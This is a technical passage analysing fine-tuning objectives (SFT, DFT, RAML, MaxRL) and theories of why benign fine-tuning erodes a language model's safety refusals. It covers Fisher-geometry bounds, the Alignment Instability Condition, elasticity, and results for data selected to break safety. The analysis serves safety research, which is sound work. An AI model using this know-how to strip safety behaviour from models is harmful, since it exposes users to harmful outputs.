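This is the SFT gradient with a token weight of $p^\alpha$. At α = 1 the loss is $1-p$ and the weight is $p$, as in DFT.

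The last two columns of the table multiply the weight by $1-p$, which gives the upward push on the example token's logit.

| α | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.9 | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| 1 (DFT) | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes the improbable token about ten times as hard as the probable one, and DFT does roughly the reverse. At α = 0.5, the two tokens get almost equal pushes. For the answer "Ask your doctor", SFT pushes the three words by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, while DFT pushes them by 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16. The share of the total push that goes to "Ask" is therefore 56% under SFT and 18% under DFT.

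As α approaches zero, the loss and gradient converge to those of SFT at any fixed probability above zero, but slowly for very improbable tokens. At α = 0.1, a token with a probability of one in a million has a weight of only 0.25. The loss also rises only to 1/α as $p$ approaches zero, whereas the SFT loss grows without limit.

DFT has the same gradient as the loss $1-p$ but a different loss value. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DFT, defines the loss as $-p\log p$, with the first factor held constant when computing the gradient. If that factor were not held constant, the derivative would be $-(1+\log p)$. This is positive whenever $p$ is below about 0.37, so training would then make "Ask" less probable.

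### Notation in the 2025 and 2026 papers

The papers use parameters for this family that run in opposite directions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use α in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* and derive the family from the Tsallis logarithm, a generalised logarithm with an index $q = 1-\alpha$. They note that for α between 0 and 1 it is the generalised cross-entropy loss, which researchers already used for training on mislabelled data. Lin and Ie (2026) use only $q$ in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*

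| Source | Parameter | Likelihood | Loss 1 − p | What p is the probability of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | None | – | DFT, same gradient | One token |
| Li and colleagues | α | α = 0 | α = 1 | One token |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | α, or q = 1 − α | α = 0, q = 1 | α = 1, q = 0 | One token |
| Lin and Ie | q | q = 1 | q = 0 | The correct final answer, by any reasoning |

Lin and Ie also measure weights relative to the loss $1-p$, which is at the opposite end of the scale from likelihood. Their gradient is larger than that of $1-p$ by a factor of $p^{-q}$. At $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.5$, the same update is 10 times the gradient of $1-p$ and 0.1 times the maximum-likelihood gradient.

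### Optimum and speed

If the data contain one continuation per context, every loss in the family is lowest when that continuation has probability 1. If they contain several, with shares $d_k$, setting the derivative to zero under the constraint that probabilities add to 1 gives

$$p_k \propto d_k^{\,1/(1-\alpha)} \qquad (0 \le \alpha < 1).$$

If two continuations appear 60% and 40% of the time in the training data, the SFT optimum gives them those same probabilities. At α = 0.5 the optimum is 69% and 31%, and at α = 1 it puts all the probability on the more common continuation. Lin and Ie prove the same result in their own notation. A theorem by Wang, Liu and colleagues states that the true distribution is the optimum for every α, but this example contradicts it, because at α = 0.5 the average loss is lower at 69/31 (0.558) than at 60/40 (0.564).

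The exponent most affects how quickly an improbable token becomes probable. Lin and Ie find that, when training takes infinitely small steps, $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^{1+\alpha}$, as long as the sensitivity of $\log p$ to the weights stays roughly constant. Under that assumption, the relative times to reach a probability of 0.5 are as follows.

| Starting probability | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
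|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 98 |
| 0.0001 | 8.5 | 197 | 9,998 |

DFT may therefore barely change a harmful opening to which an aligned model assigns a very low probability, at least in a short run. The same applies to an equally unlikely but harmless fact that the developer wants to teach. Lin and Ie found a similar trade-off when they corrupted 20% of the labels in an experiment with financial questions. The corruption lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points at $q$ = 1 and by less than one point at $q$ = 0.75.

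### The reinforcement-learning argument for DFT

Wu and colleagues arrived at DFT by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over answers $y$ sampled from the model $\pi$. With $y^*$ for the example answer,

$$-\nabla\log\pi(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\big(-\nabla\log\pi(y)\big)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ acts as a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly. Without the factor $1/\pi(y)$, the gradient would be the usual reinforcement-learning gradient for that reward. Wu and colleagues attribute excessively large gradients and poor generalisation to this factor, and cancel it by multiplying by the probability $\pi(y)$.

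The identity is correct, but it does not show that SFT gradients are unstable. An answer with probability 0.04 would appear in 4% of samples and carry a weight of 25, so its average weight is 1. SFT trains on the example directly instead of drawing samples, and the gradient with respect to a token's logit cannot exceed 1 in magnitude. The derivation does show that SFT puts more emphasis on improbable answers than training on expected reward would.

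The practical version of DFT also departs from the argument. Cancelling the factor for a whole answer would give all three tokens of "Ask your doctor" a weight of 0.04. Wu and colleagues found whole-answer weights numerically unstable, so they used each token's own probability instead, which gives weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Training with these weights maximises the expected number of tokens the model would get right if it always received the correct preceding text. A model can score well on that measure and still rarely produce the whole answer.

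### The target behind a token loss

The target that Xie and colleagues derive for any token loss, the model's distribution minus the logit gradient, gives another way to compare these losses. For a token weight $w$, the gradient is $w(p_k - d_k)$, so the target is

$$Q_k = w\,d_k + (1-w)\,p_k.$$

In SFT, $w$ = 1 and the target for "Ask" is 1. In DFT, $w$ = 0.1 and the target for "Ask" is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The token "I", which starts a refusal, currently has a probability of 0.7, so its DFT target is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

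This resembles the mixed target of a KL anchor, but the second component is the current model rather than a frozen one. If training fitted the DFT target exactly and then recomputed it, the probability of "Ask" would go from 0.1 to 0.19, 0.34, 0.57, 0.81 and 0.97, with the gap to 1 squaring each time. The probability of the refusal opening falls gradually, and no term in the loss raises it again.

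The target view also explains how little some schedules change. Wang, Liu and colleagues propose letting α rise with the token's probability, from 0 for an impossible token to 1 for a certain one, by the formula

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

If the program treats α as a constant when computing each gradient, the weight $p^{\alpha(p)}$ never falls below about 0.89. The schedule is then nearly SFT, because α is close to zero for exactly the tokens it would otherwise affect strongly. The paper's main method, dynamic entropy fine-tuning (DEFT), sets α from how concentrated the model's whole predicted distribution is, so it can reduce the weight of "Ask" when the model is confident about "I".

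In Target-SFT, Xie and colleagues add a third model, a teacher, to the target. They keep DFT's weight on the example token but fill the remainder with a blend of the current model and the teacher, instead of the current model alone. When the teacher's share of the blend is zero, the gradient is the same as DFT's. With a teacher, the update can be strong even when the current model gives the example token a low probability, because the teacher's distribution supplies most of the target.

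### When likelihood wins and loses

Li and colleagues compared the losses $-\log p$ and $1-p$ across eight model backbones, 27 benchmarks and seven domains. Which loss worked better depended on how well the model already predicted the training answers. These are representative results, with accuracy in per cent.

| Training task | Model | Mean token probability before training | Before | −log p | 1 − p |
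|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Medical reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles drawn in text characters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, most of the gain seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens. Plain likelihood training that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 reached 32.0%, almost the same as $1-p$. In the puzzles, however, nearly every token is improbable at first, so a loss that discounts improbable tokens gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Puzzle accuracy was highest at α = 0.1, the smallest value above zero that Li and colleagues tried, and fell quickly as α approached 1. Likelihood also did better than $1-p$ in all seven low-resource languages they tested, but in programming $1-p$ scored 77.8% and likelihood 74.7%.

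They report the same pattern in general instruction tuning. In head-to-head comparisons, the model trained with $1-p$ won 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. But the learning rate fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ over the same range, so model size may not be the only cause of the increase.

Prior knowledge of the subject also does not determine whether SFT or the probability-weighted loss works better. Xie and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on two sets of mathematical solutions. With NuminaMath, SFT reached 23.9% and the weighted loss 37.3%. With OpenR1, SFT reached 40.6% and the weighted loss 32.2%. On medical data, their Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.4% after SFT and 38.6% with the weighted loss, a much wider gap than Li and colleagues found with the same model and training set. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times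 as high, which may be part of the reason.

DFT can leave a model worse than it was before training. In the medical experiment by Zhu, Su and colleagues described earlier, DFT lowered Llama 2's average score from 31.4% to 29.2%, while SFT raised it to 33.4%. These studies measured task performance, not refusals, so a better score for DFT is no evidence that it preserves safety behaviour.

### Rewards that define the training answers

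A reward can enter likelihood training through the choice of answers. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), which Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, samples a training answer $y$ with probability

$$q(y) \propto \exp\!\big(r(y,y^*)/\tau\big)$$

and then raises its likelihood. The reward $r$ measures similarity to the example $y^*$, for instance as minus the number of word edits between them. The temperature τ sets how far the samples stray.

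Suppose the only other possible answers are twenty that are each one edit away from the example. The example has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of $e^{-1/\tau}$. The example makes up 12% of the training answers at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.2, and more than 99.9% at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the loss, gradient and optimum all become those of SFT, provided the example is the only answer with the highest reward. If several answers tied, the training distribution would approach an equal mixture of them.

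RAML is maximum-likelihood training on altered data at any temperature, because $q$ does not depend on the model. Norouzi and colleagues got their best results in speech recognition and translation with temperatures so high that training rarely used the original answers.

"Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction" also shows how close RAML is to reinforcement learning. RAML minimises KL($q$ ‖ model). Maximising expected reward plus τ times the entropy of the model's answers minimises KL(model ‖ $q$). Both objectives have the same optimum if the model can represent $q$, but RAML samples from a fixed distribution, while reinforcement learning samples from the model as it changes during training.

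Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, place both kinds of training in one framework. It introduces an auxiliary distribution $q$ over answers and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \beta\,H(q),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $H$ is entropy. This α is a penalty weight and has nothing to do with the exponent above. Training alternates between two steps. One computes the best $q$ for the current model,

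$$q(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y) + R(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right),$$

and the other trains the model by maximum likelihood on answers from $q$.

Tan and colleagues recover SFT by letting α → 0, setting β = 1, and using a reward of 1 for an exact match with the example and minus infinity for anything else. This puts all of $q$'s probability on the example. With a graded reward and the same α and β, the framework gives RAML at a temperature of 1.

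The SFT case works because every answer other than the example has a reward of minus infinity. Those answers have zero probability under $q$ whatever the values of α and β, so the limit in α is not strictly needed. If they had a reward of 0 instead, then at α = 1 and β = 0, an example answer that the model gives a probability of 0.04 would receive only about 10% of $q$, and the model's other answers would receive the rest.

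### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, relate the two kinds of training by an inequality. Let μ be the source of the candidate answers, such as human writers or another model, and let the reward be 1 for answers that pass curation and 0 for the rest. The model's expected reward is an average over μ with each answer weighted by $\pi_\theta/\mu$. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

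$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[R\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\right] \ge c\,\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{curated}}\big[\log\pi_\theta - \log\mu\big]\Big),$$

where $c$ is the share of μ's answers that pass. Only $\log\pi_\theta$ depends on the model being trained, so maximising the right-hand side is SFT on the curated answers.

Suppose only one answer passes and μ produces it 20% of the time. If the model also produces it 20% of the time, the bound equals the expected reward of 0.2. If the model produces it 80% of the time, the bound is 0.48 and the true reward is 0.8. At 4%, the bound is −0.12 and the true reward is 0.04. The bound loosens as the model diverges from μ. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by weighting examples, which leads to the importance-weighted SFT described earlier.

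Zhu, Su and colleagues state the inequality without the constant terms. Its right-hand side is then never positive, and the expected reward is never negative, so the inequality is true but uninformative. They also prove that DFT has a strictly tighter bound than SFT when the model gives its training examples unequal probabilities. For two examples with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the average log-probability is −1.50 with equal weights and −0.96 with DFT's weights. Both values are negative, so even the tighter bound is uninformative about the expected reward, which is already known to be at least zero.

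### Maximum likelihood of a correct outcome

Some tasks have a checker but no example answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the success rate $p$, the probability that an answer sampled from the model passes the check. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $p$. The paper proposes maximising $\log p$, which has the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

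Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Keeping the first $T$ terms defines an objective called MaxRL, whose gradient is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

At $T = 1$, the weight is 1 and the objective is ordinary reinforcement learning. As $T$ goes to infinity, the weight approaches $1/p$ and the objective approaches the log-likelihood of success. The table also includes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method that divides rewards by their standard deviation.

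| Success rate | T = 1 | T = 10 | T → ∞ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.6 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

These weights multiply $\nabla p$, whereas the token weights above multiply $\nabla\log p$. On the latter scale, the MaxRL weight is $1-(1-p)^T$. At a success rate of 0.1, this weight is 0.1 for $T=1$ and 0.65 for $T=10$, and it approaches 1 as $T$ grows. MaxRL therefore has the same two endpoints as the exponent family, with the success rate in place of a token's probability.

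The number of sampled answers, $N$, sets $T$. The program averages $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct answers only, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning divides the sum of those gradients by $N$. With a success rate of 0.1 and ten samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is 65%, which produces the weight of 0.65. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. The practical algorithm also subtracts a baseline and skips prompts with no correct answers, which makes its order $N-1$.

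The likelihood here is that of any correct outcome, not of a given demonstration. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, so its success rate is 0.1. In the limit of large $T$, the gradient puts 80% of its weight on A and 20% on B, in proportion to these probabilities. SFT on a demonstration of B puts all its weight on B, and at its optimum the model no longer produces A, whereas any mixture of A and B is optimal when training for a correct outcome. Lin and Ie show that SFT on written-out reasoning maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the final answer. In this example, the log-likelihood of B is −3.9, which is below the −2.3 for a correct outcome.

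The distinction disappears when only one output is correct. The paper tests this on image classification, where cross-entropy on the label is the exact objective. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy training, while ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress from its low initial success rate. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were also trained on about 50,000 mathematical problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks, and GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to find a correct answer, given a perfect checker.

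### Which of these objectives contain an anchor

| Objective | Limit | Result | Sense of reduction | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − p^α)/α | α → 0 | SFT | Loss, gradient and optimum | None |
| DFT | None | Gradient of 1 − p | Same optimum as SFT with one continuation per context | None |
| Likelihood above a probability threshold | Threshold → 0 | SFT | Loss and gradient | None |
| Target-SFT | Teacher's share → 0 | DFT | Gradient | The teacher, if it is the aligned model |
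| RAML | τ → 0 | SFT | Loss, gradient and optimum | None |
| Framework of Tan and colleagues | All-or-nothing reward | SFT | Gradient and optimum | None: the KL term uses the current model |
| MaxRL | T → ∞ | Likelihood of a correct outcome | Gradient | None |
| Lin and Ie's family | q → 1 | Likelihood of a correct final answer | Loss and gradient | None |

A KL or entropy term does not by itself anchor the model to its aligned starting point. The KL term of Tan and colleagues compares $q$ with the latest version of the model, so it does not penalise drift that has already occurred. The entropy bonus in regularised reinforcement learning pulls the model towards a uniform distribution over answers, which carries no information about the aligned model's refusals.

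Target-SFT comes closest to having an anchor. In the experiments, the teacher is an instruction-tuned model and the student is a pretrained one. If a developer fine-tuned an aligned model and used a frozen copy of it as the teacher, the rest of the target would pull the model towards that copy, though only on the training texts.

Small token weights can slow a model's drift from its starting point without limiting how far it drifts. Zhu, Su and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the original model during medical fine-tuning and found that it grew large under DFT but stayed low when they added the KL term that turns DFT into ASFT.

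## Theory: why likelihood training does not protect refusals

An objective that reduces to SFT has the same side effects as SFT on prompts outside the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain few or no harmful requests, so these side effects determine how often the model still refuses them.

### The missing restoring force

As in the earlier cookery example, the SFT loss depends only on the model's predictions for the training prompts, so its derivative with respect to the prediction for any other prompt is zero.

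This alone would leave refusals untouched. A lookup table with a separate entry for every prompt could learn recipes without altering its entry for a request about weapons. A language model uses the same weights for both, so a training step on one prompt also shifts the logits on the other. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, build on a first-order formula for this shift,

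$$\Delta z_o \approx \eta\,K_{ou}\,(d_u - p_u),$$

where $u$ is the training prompt, $o$ is the other prompt and η is the learning rate. The vector $d_u - p_u$ is the gap between the example and the model's prediction. The matrix $K_{ou}$ holds the inner products of the two prompts' logit gradients with respect to the weights, so it measures how far the prompts depend on the same weights. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that an overlap of this kind sets a lower bound on unintended changes elsewhere, though for a least-squares objective and not for cross-entropy.

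Once refusals have weakened, the SFT loss has no term that opposes the change. A KL anchor evaluated on harmful prompts would be such a term. Under SFT alone, the refusal rate on a harmful prompt can fall from 99% to 50% without adding anything to the loss or the gradient. Later steps may raise the rate again through the shared weights, but only by chance.

The argument explains why harm can accumulate, but it applies equally to every ability that the training data leave out, such as writing in French. It also doesn't explain why the model would refuse less, since minimising the loss on recipes could just as well make it refuse more. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that generic forgetting alone is not an adequate explanation, because fine-tuning displaces the internal structures that produce refusals. However, its experiment used ten harmful examples, which train the model directly against refusing.

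### Why the drift goes towards compliance

The direction has to come from the data and from $K$. Let $S$ be the probability that the model responds safely to a harmful prompt. Let $a$ be its distribution over opening tokens when the answer turns out safe, and $b$ the distribution when it turns out unsafe. For answers of a single token, Huang and colleagues derive

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\,(a-b)^{\top}K\,(d-p).$$

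Refusals become rarer when training favours tokens that $K$ links more strongly to unsafe answers than to safe ones. Ordinary instruction data tend to have this effect because nearly every answer complies with its request. On harmless prompts, training raises the probability of openings such as "Ask" or "Here" and lowers any probability given to "I can't". If $K$ carries those changes over to harmful prompts with the same sign, the model complies with those prompts more often too. Training with the same likelihood loss on data with enough refusals would make refusals more common.

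The factor $S(1-S)$ is 0.0475 when the model refuses 95% of the time and 0.25 when it refuses half the time. The same push therefore has about five times as much effect on a model that has eroded to the point where it now refuses only half the time.

### A toy model with one shared logit

Suppose a model can only answer or refuse. It refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.95 and a benign prompt with probability 0.01. A single trainable number $s$, which starts at zero, shifts the log-odds of answering on both prompts.

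The log-odds of refusing the harmful prompt are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If benign training raises $s$ to 3, they fall to −0.06 and the refusal probability becomes 0.49. On the benign prompt, refusals fall from 1% to 0.05%, which lowers the SFT loss by less than 0.01. The gradient on $s$ equals the refusal probability on the benign prompt, so the gradient shrinks about twentyfold over this shift. It never changes sign, and with unlimited training the refusal probability on the harmful prompt would approach zero.

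We can now add an anchor, λ · KL(reference ‖ model), where the reference is the starting model. At $s$ = 3, this divergence is 0.02 on the benign prompt and 0.52 on the harmful one. The model was already almost certain to answer the benign prompt, so even a large shift in log-odds barely changes its behaviour on that prompt.

The table gives the refusal probability on the harmful prompt, with λ = 0.1 and the anchored objectives trained to their optimum. In the last column, $s$ affects the harmful prompt twice as strongly, shifting its log-odds by $2s$.

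| Training | Equal response | Double response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SFT until $s$ = 3 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| SFT with anchor on the benign prompt | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| SFT with anchor on the harmful prompt | 0.90 | 0.91 |

An anchor on the benign prompt stops $s$ at 2.4 in both columns, because measurements on that prompt don't depend on how the model responds to the harmful one. An anchor on the harmful prompt stops $s$ at 0.73 in one case and 0.30 in the other. This second anchor needs harmful prompts during training but no newly written answers, since the reference model supplies the target distribution.

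A model's outputs before training also don't show how strongly it will respond to an update. Two models can give identical answers to every prompt and still change differently after the same update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) conclude that certifying a model's behaviour after an update requires looking at the weights, the update rule or the updated model itself.

Using one shared logit exaggerates the problem, because real models can distinguish a recipe from a weapon request and many of their weights affect the two differently. How much a benign update changes refusals therefore depends on its direction in weight space.

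### What random updates would do

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive a model's output distribution is to small changes in its weights. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, compute it on the prompts and answers that represent alignment. The damage to alignment from a weight change δ is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,$$

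and updates that keep the damage below a chosen limit lie inside an ellipsoid. This is the anchor on the harmful prompt in geometric form. An anchor computed on benign prompts would have a different matrix and a different ellipsoid. The formula holds only for small changes: for the shift of 3 in the toy model, it gives 0.21 where the actual divergence is 0.52.

If updates pointed in random directions, they would do almost no harm. Suppose a model has 3 billion weights and its safety behaviour is sensitive to only 1,000 directions. On average, a random update has one three-millionth of its squared length in those directions. The expected damage from a random update of length $\ell$ in $n$ dimensions is $\ell^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the sensitivities in all directions.

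Benign fine-tuning often does much more harm than this, so its updates cannot be random with respect to safety. There are at least two possible explanations. The gradient may have a substantial component in the sensitive directions from the first step, or it may start almost perpendicular to them and turn towards them during training.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, develop a theory of this turning. It concerns training updates that look safe at the start, when a first-order calculation finds no overlap with the sensitive directions. Let $g$ be the initial fine-tuning gradient, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and $P$ the projection onto the sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition (AIC) consists of three properties:

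- **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all of the sensitivity in $F$ lies in a few directions, each with at least a set minimum.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the component of $g$ in those directions, $\|Pg\|$, is at most a small number ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|$ is at least some γ above zero, so a step along the gradient creates a new gradient component in the sensitive directions.

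If training follows the gradient continuously for a time $t$, the weights move by

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg + O(t^3).$$

The first term almost vanishes in the sensitive directions because of the initial orthogonality, which leaves a drift of at least about γt²/2 in units weighted by $F$. Damage is half the square of that drift, or at least about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the damage by 16.

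A model with two weights shows how this happens. Let $x$ be useful for the task and let safety depend only on $y$, with a damage of y²/2. The fine-tuning loss is

$$L = -x + 0.1\,xy.$$

At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient has no component along $y$. But as $x$ grows, the slope along $y$ becomes 0.1$x$, and training starts to move $y$ too. For short times, $x$ ≈ $t$ and $y$ ≈ −0.05t². The damage is 0.00125 at $t$ = 1 and 0.02 at $t$ = 2.

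Damage that grows as $t^4$ starts slowly. If the gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the beginning, the drift would grow in proportion to $t$ and the damage to $t^2$, so doubling the time would multiply the damage by only 4. In short enough runs, this direct overlap causes more damage than the curvature effect. Projecting the sensitive component out of the gradient once, before training, removes the direct overlap but does not stop curvature from later turning the gradient toward the sensitive directions.

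### Assumptions and a gap in the proof

The result assumes continuous gradient descent on a smooth loss, but practical fine-tuning takes finite steps on small batches, usually with an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient. The theory also assumes that the aligned model matches the ideal distribution of answers on alignment prompts, or at least that $F$ gives a lower bound on the damage near the starting point. It covers only an initial period of unspecified length.

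The sensitive directions can rotate during training. This rotation also contributes at order t², so the guarantee holds only if the curvature coupling outweighs it.

The step from drift to damage has a gap. The published argument allows an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small $t$ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at $t$ = 0.1). The error shrinks to order t⁴ if the initial gradient leaves the answers to alignment prompts exactly unchanged to first order. Even then, part of the remaining error comes from the curvature of the model's own outputs, and the three conditions do not rule out that this part cancels some of the drift. The fourth power is a plausible rate under the AIC, but the conditions as stated do not guarantee it.

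### Tests of the theory

The AIC paper tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. It estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found its sensitivity concentrated in a few directions. Part of this concentration comes from the method, because an average over 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with any sensitivity, out of the 4,096 in the calculation.

They then fine-tuned both models on several datasets and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

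| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmless instructions selected to break safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

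For each run they also calculated an overlap score, δᵀFδ, from the final weight change. When they trained all weights, the scores for bad advice and openly harmful data were clearly higher than those for ordinary benign data. The selected instructions were an exception. They did a lot of damage, but their overlap looked ordinary. With LoRA, overlap and harmfulness had no clear relation.

These results support the idea that harm depends on an update's direction, but they do not test the mechanism specific to the AIC. A high overlap at the end of training is equally consistent with a gradient that pointed into the sensitive directions from the start. The researchers did not measure curvature coupling, which needs too much computation at this scale, or report how damage grew with training time, so the fourth-power law is untested.

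Other measurements raise doubts about the first two conditions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* found that safety does not occupy weight directions of its own. Low-rank sensitivity could still hold if the directions that matter for safety also matter for ordinary tasks. But benign gradients would then probably overlap with those directions from the first step, contrary to initial orthogonality. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that alignment makes a model's safety-related Fisher geometry flatter than the baseline's, and that benign fine-tuning concentrates the sensitivity again in the feed-forward modules of late layers. If so, some of the sharpness in the theory's first condition arises only during fine-tuning.

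Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset. They projected its weight changes onto "danger" directions obtained by fine-tuning on harmful answers. Drift along these directions was fastest at first, reaching 6.0 while the safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, even as the safety score dropped below 1.0. A drift that grows as t² should start slowly and speed up.

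This is only indirect evidence against the AIC, however, because the danger directions are not the AIC's sensitive directions. Wang and colleagues also built their danger directions with SFT and their safety direction with DPO, so some of the drift towards danger may only reflect what SFT runs have in common.

### Is degradation inevitable?

In an abstract from June 2026, Springer and colleagues describe sufficient conditions under which protection based on the initial gradient "can fail". The mathematics supports this claim, but not the stronger statements that degradation is "structurally inevitable" and an intrinsic property of gradient descent. The result depends on the AIC holding, and nobody has shown that most models and tasks satisfy it.

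The theory's own experiments also include runs with no measured harm. Llama trained with LoRA scored 1.10 after fine-tuning on either the summaries or the mathematics problems, compared with 1.11 before, and other benign fine-tuning runs have also done little damage. A change too small to show up in these scores would still count as degradation under the theory, but it would matter much less in practice.

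Changing the objective can also weaken the mechanism. In the model with two weights, an anchor on the safety prompts pulls $y$ back towards zero. When the anchor term is weighted by 10, the drift at $t = 1$ is about 0.009, compared with 0.05 without the anchor, and the damage is about thirty times smaller. Like any anchor to the starting model, it has no effect on the first step, so some drift is still unavoidable in this example.

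### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give another reason for the direction of drift in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that further training makes a model revert towards its pretraining behaviour because pretraining used far more data than alignment. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, a tendency to stay near the pretrained distribution, and rebound, a tendency to return to it faster after deeper alignment.

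Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor of its training data, since a text's negative log-probability is also its ideal code length. Their theorem is that if the pretraining data are $k$ times as large as the alignment data, training on a small third dataset changes the fit to the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. With a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, alignment would deteriorate roughly a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare the datasets to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

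The theorem depends heavily on how texts are distributed within each dataset. Ji and colleagues assume a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts have most of the probability, and call this assumption their main theoretical limitation. If the three datasets had no texts in common and the model fitted their union exactly, the ratio would be 1 instead of $k$. For example, if the two existing datasets had sizes of 1,000 and 1, adding a third of size 0.1 would raise the loss on both by the same amount, 0.0001.

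It also describes a model that fits all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning uses only the new one. The SFT loss contains no pretraining text, just as it contains no harmful prompts, so it does not directly move the weights back towards the pretrained model. For elasticity to occur, pretraining must have some lasting effect on the weights that causes this movement, and the compression argument does not identify one.

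The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, but they don't test benign fine-tuning. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved successive checkpoints during SFT, then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training on earlier checkpoints' outputs produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. Those outputs may have been more predictable, which would also lower the loss.

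In the rebound experiments, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, lost safety faster and ended up less safe. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. A larger gradient on improbable unsafe answers could explain the faster fall but not the worse final result, because in the toy model with one shared logit, a run that starts safer can never end less safe after the same training. The extra safe training must therefore have changed something besides the starting refusal rate.

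Huang and colleagues propose that this is the variety of the model's safe answers. Suppose the model reacts to the training prompts as it does to harmful ones, the training answers share no tokens with its current answers, and $K$ is the identity matrix. Their formula then becomes

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\left[-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\right].$$

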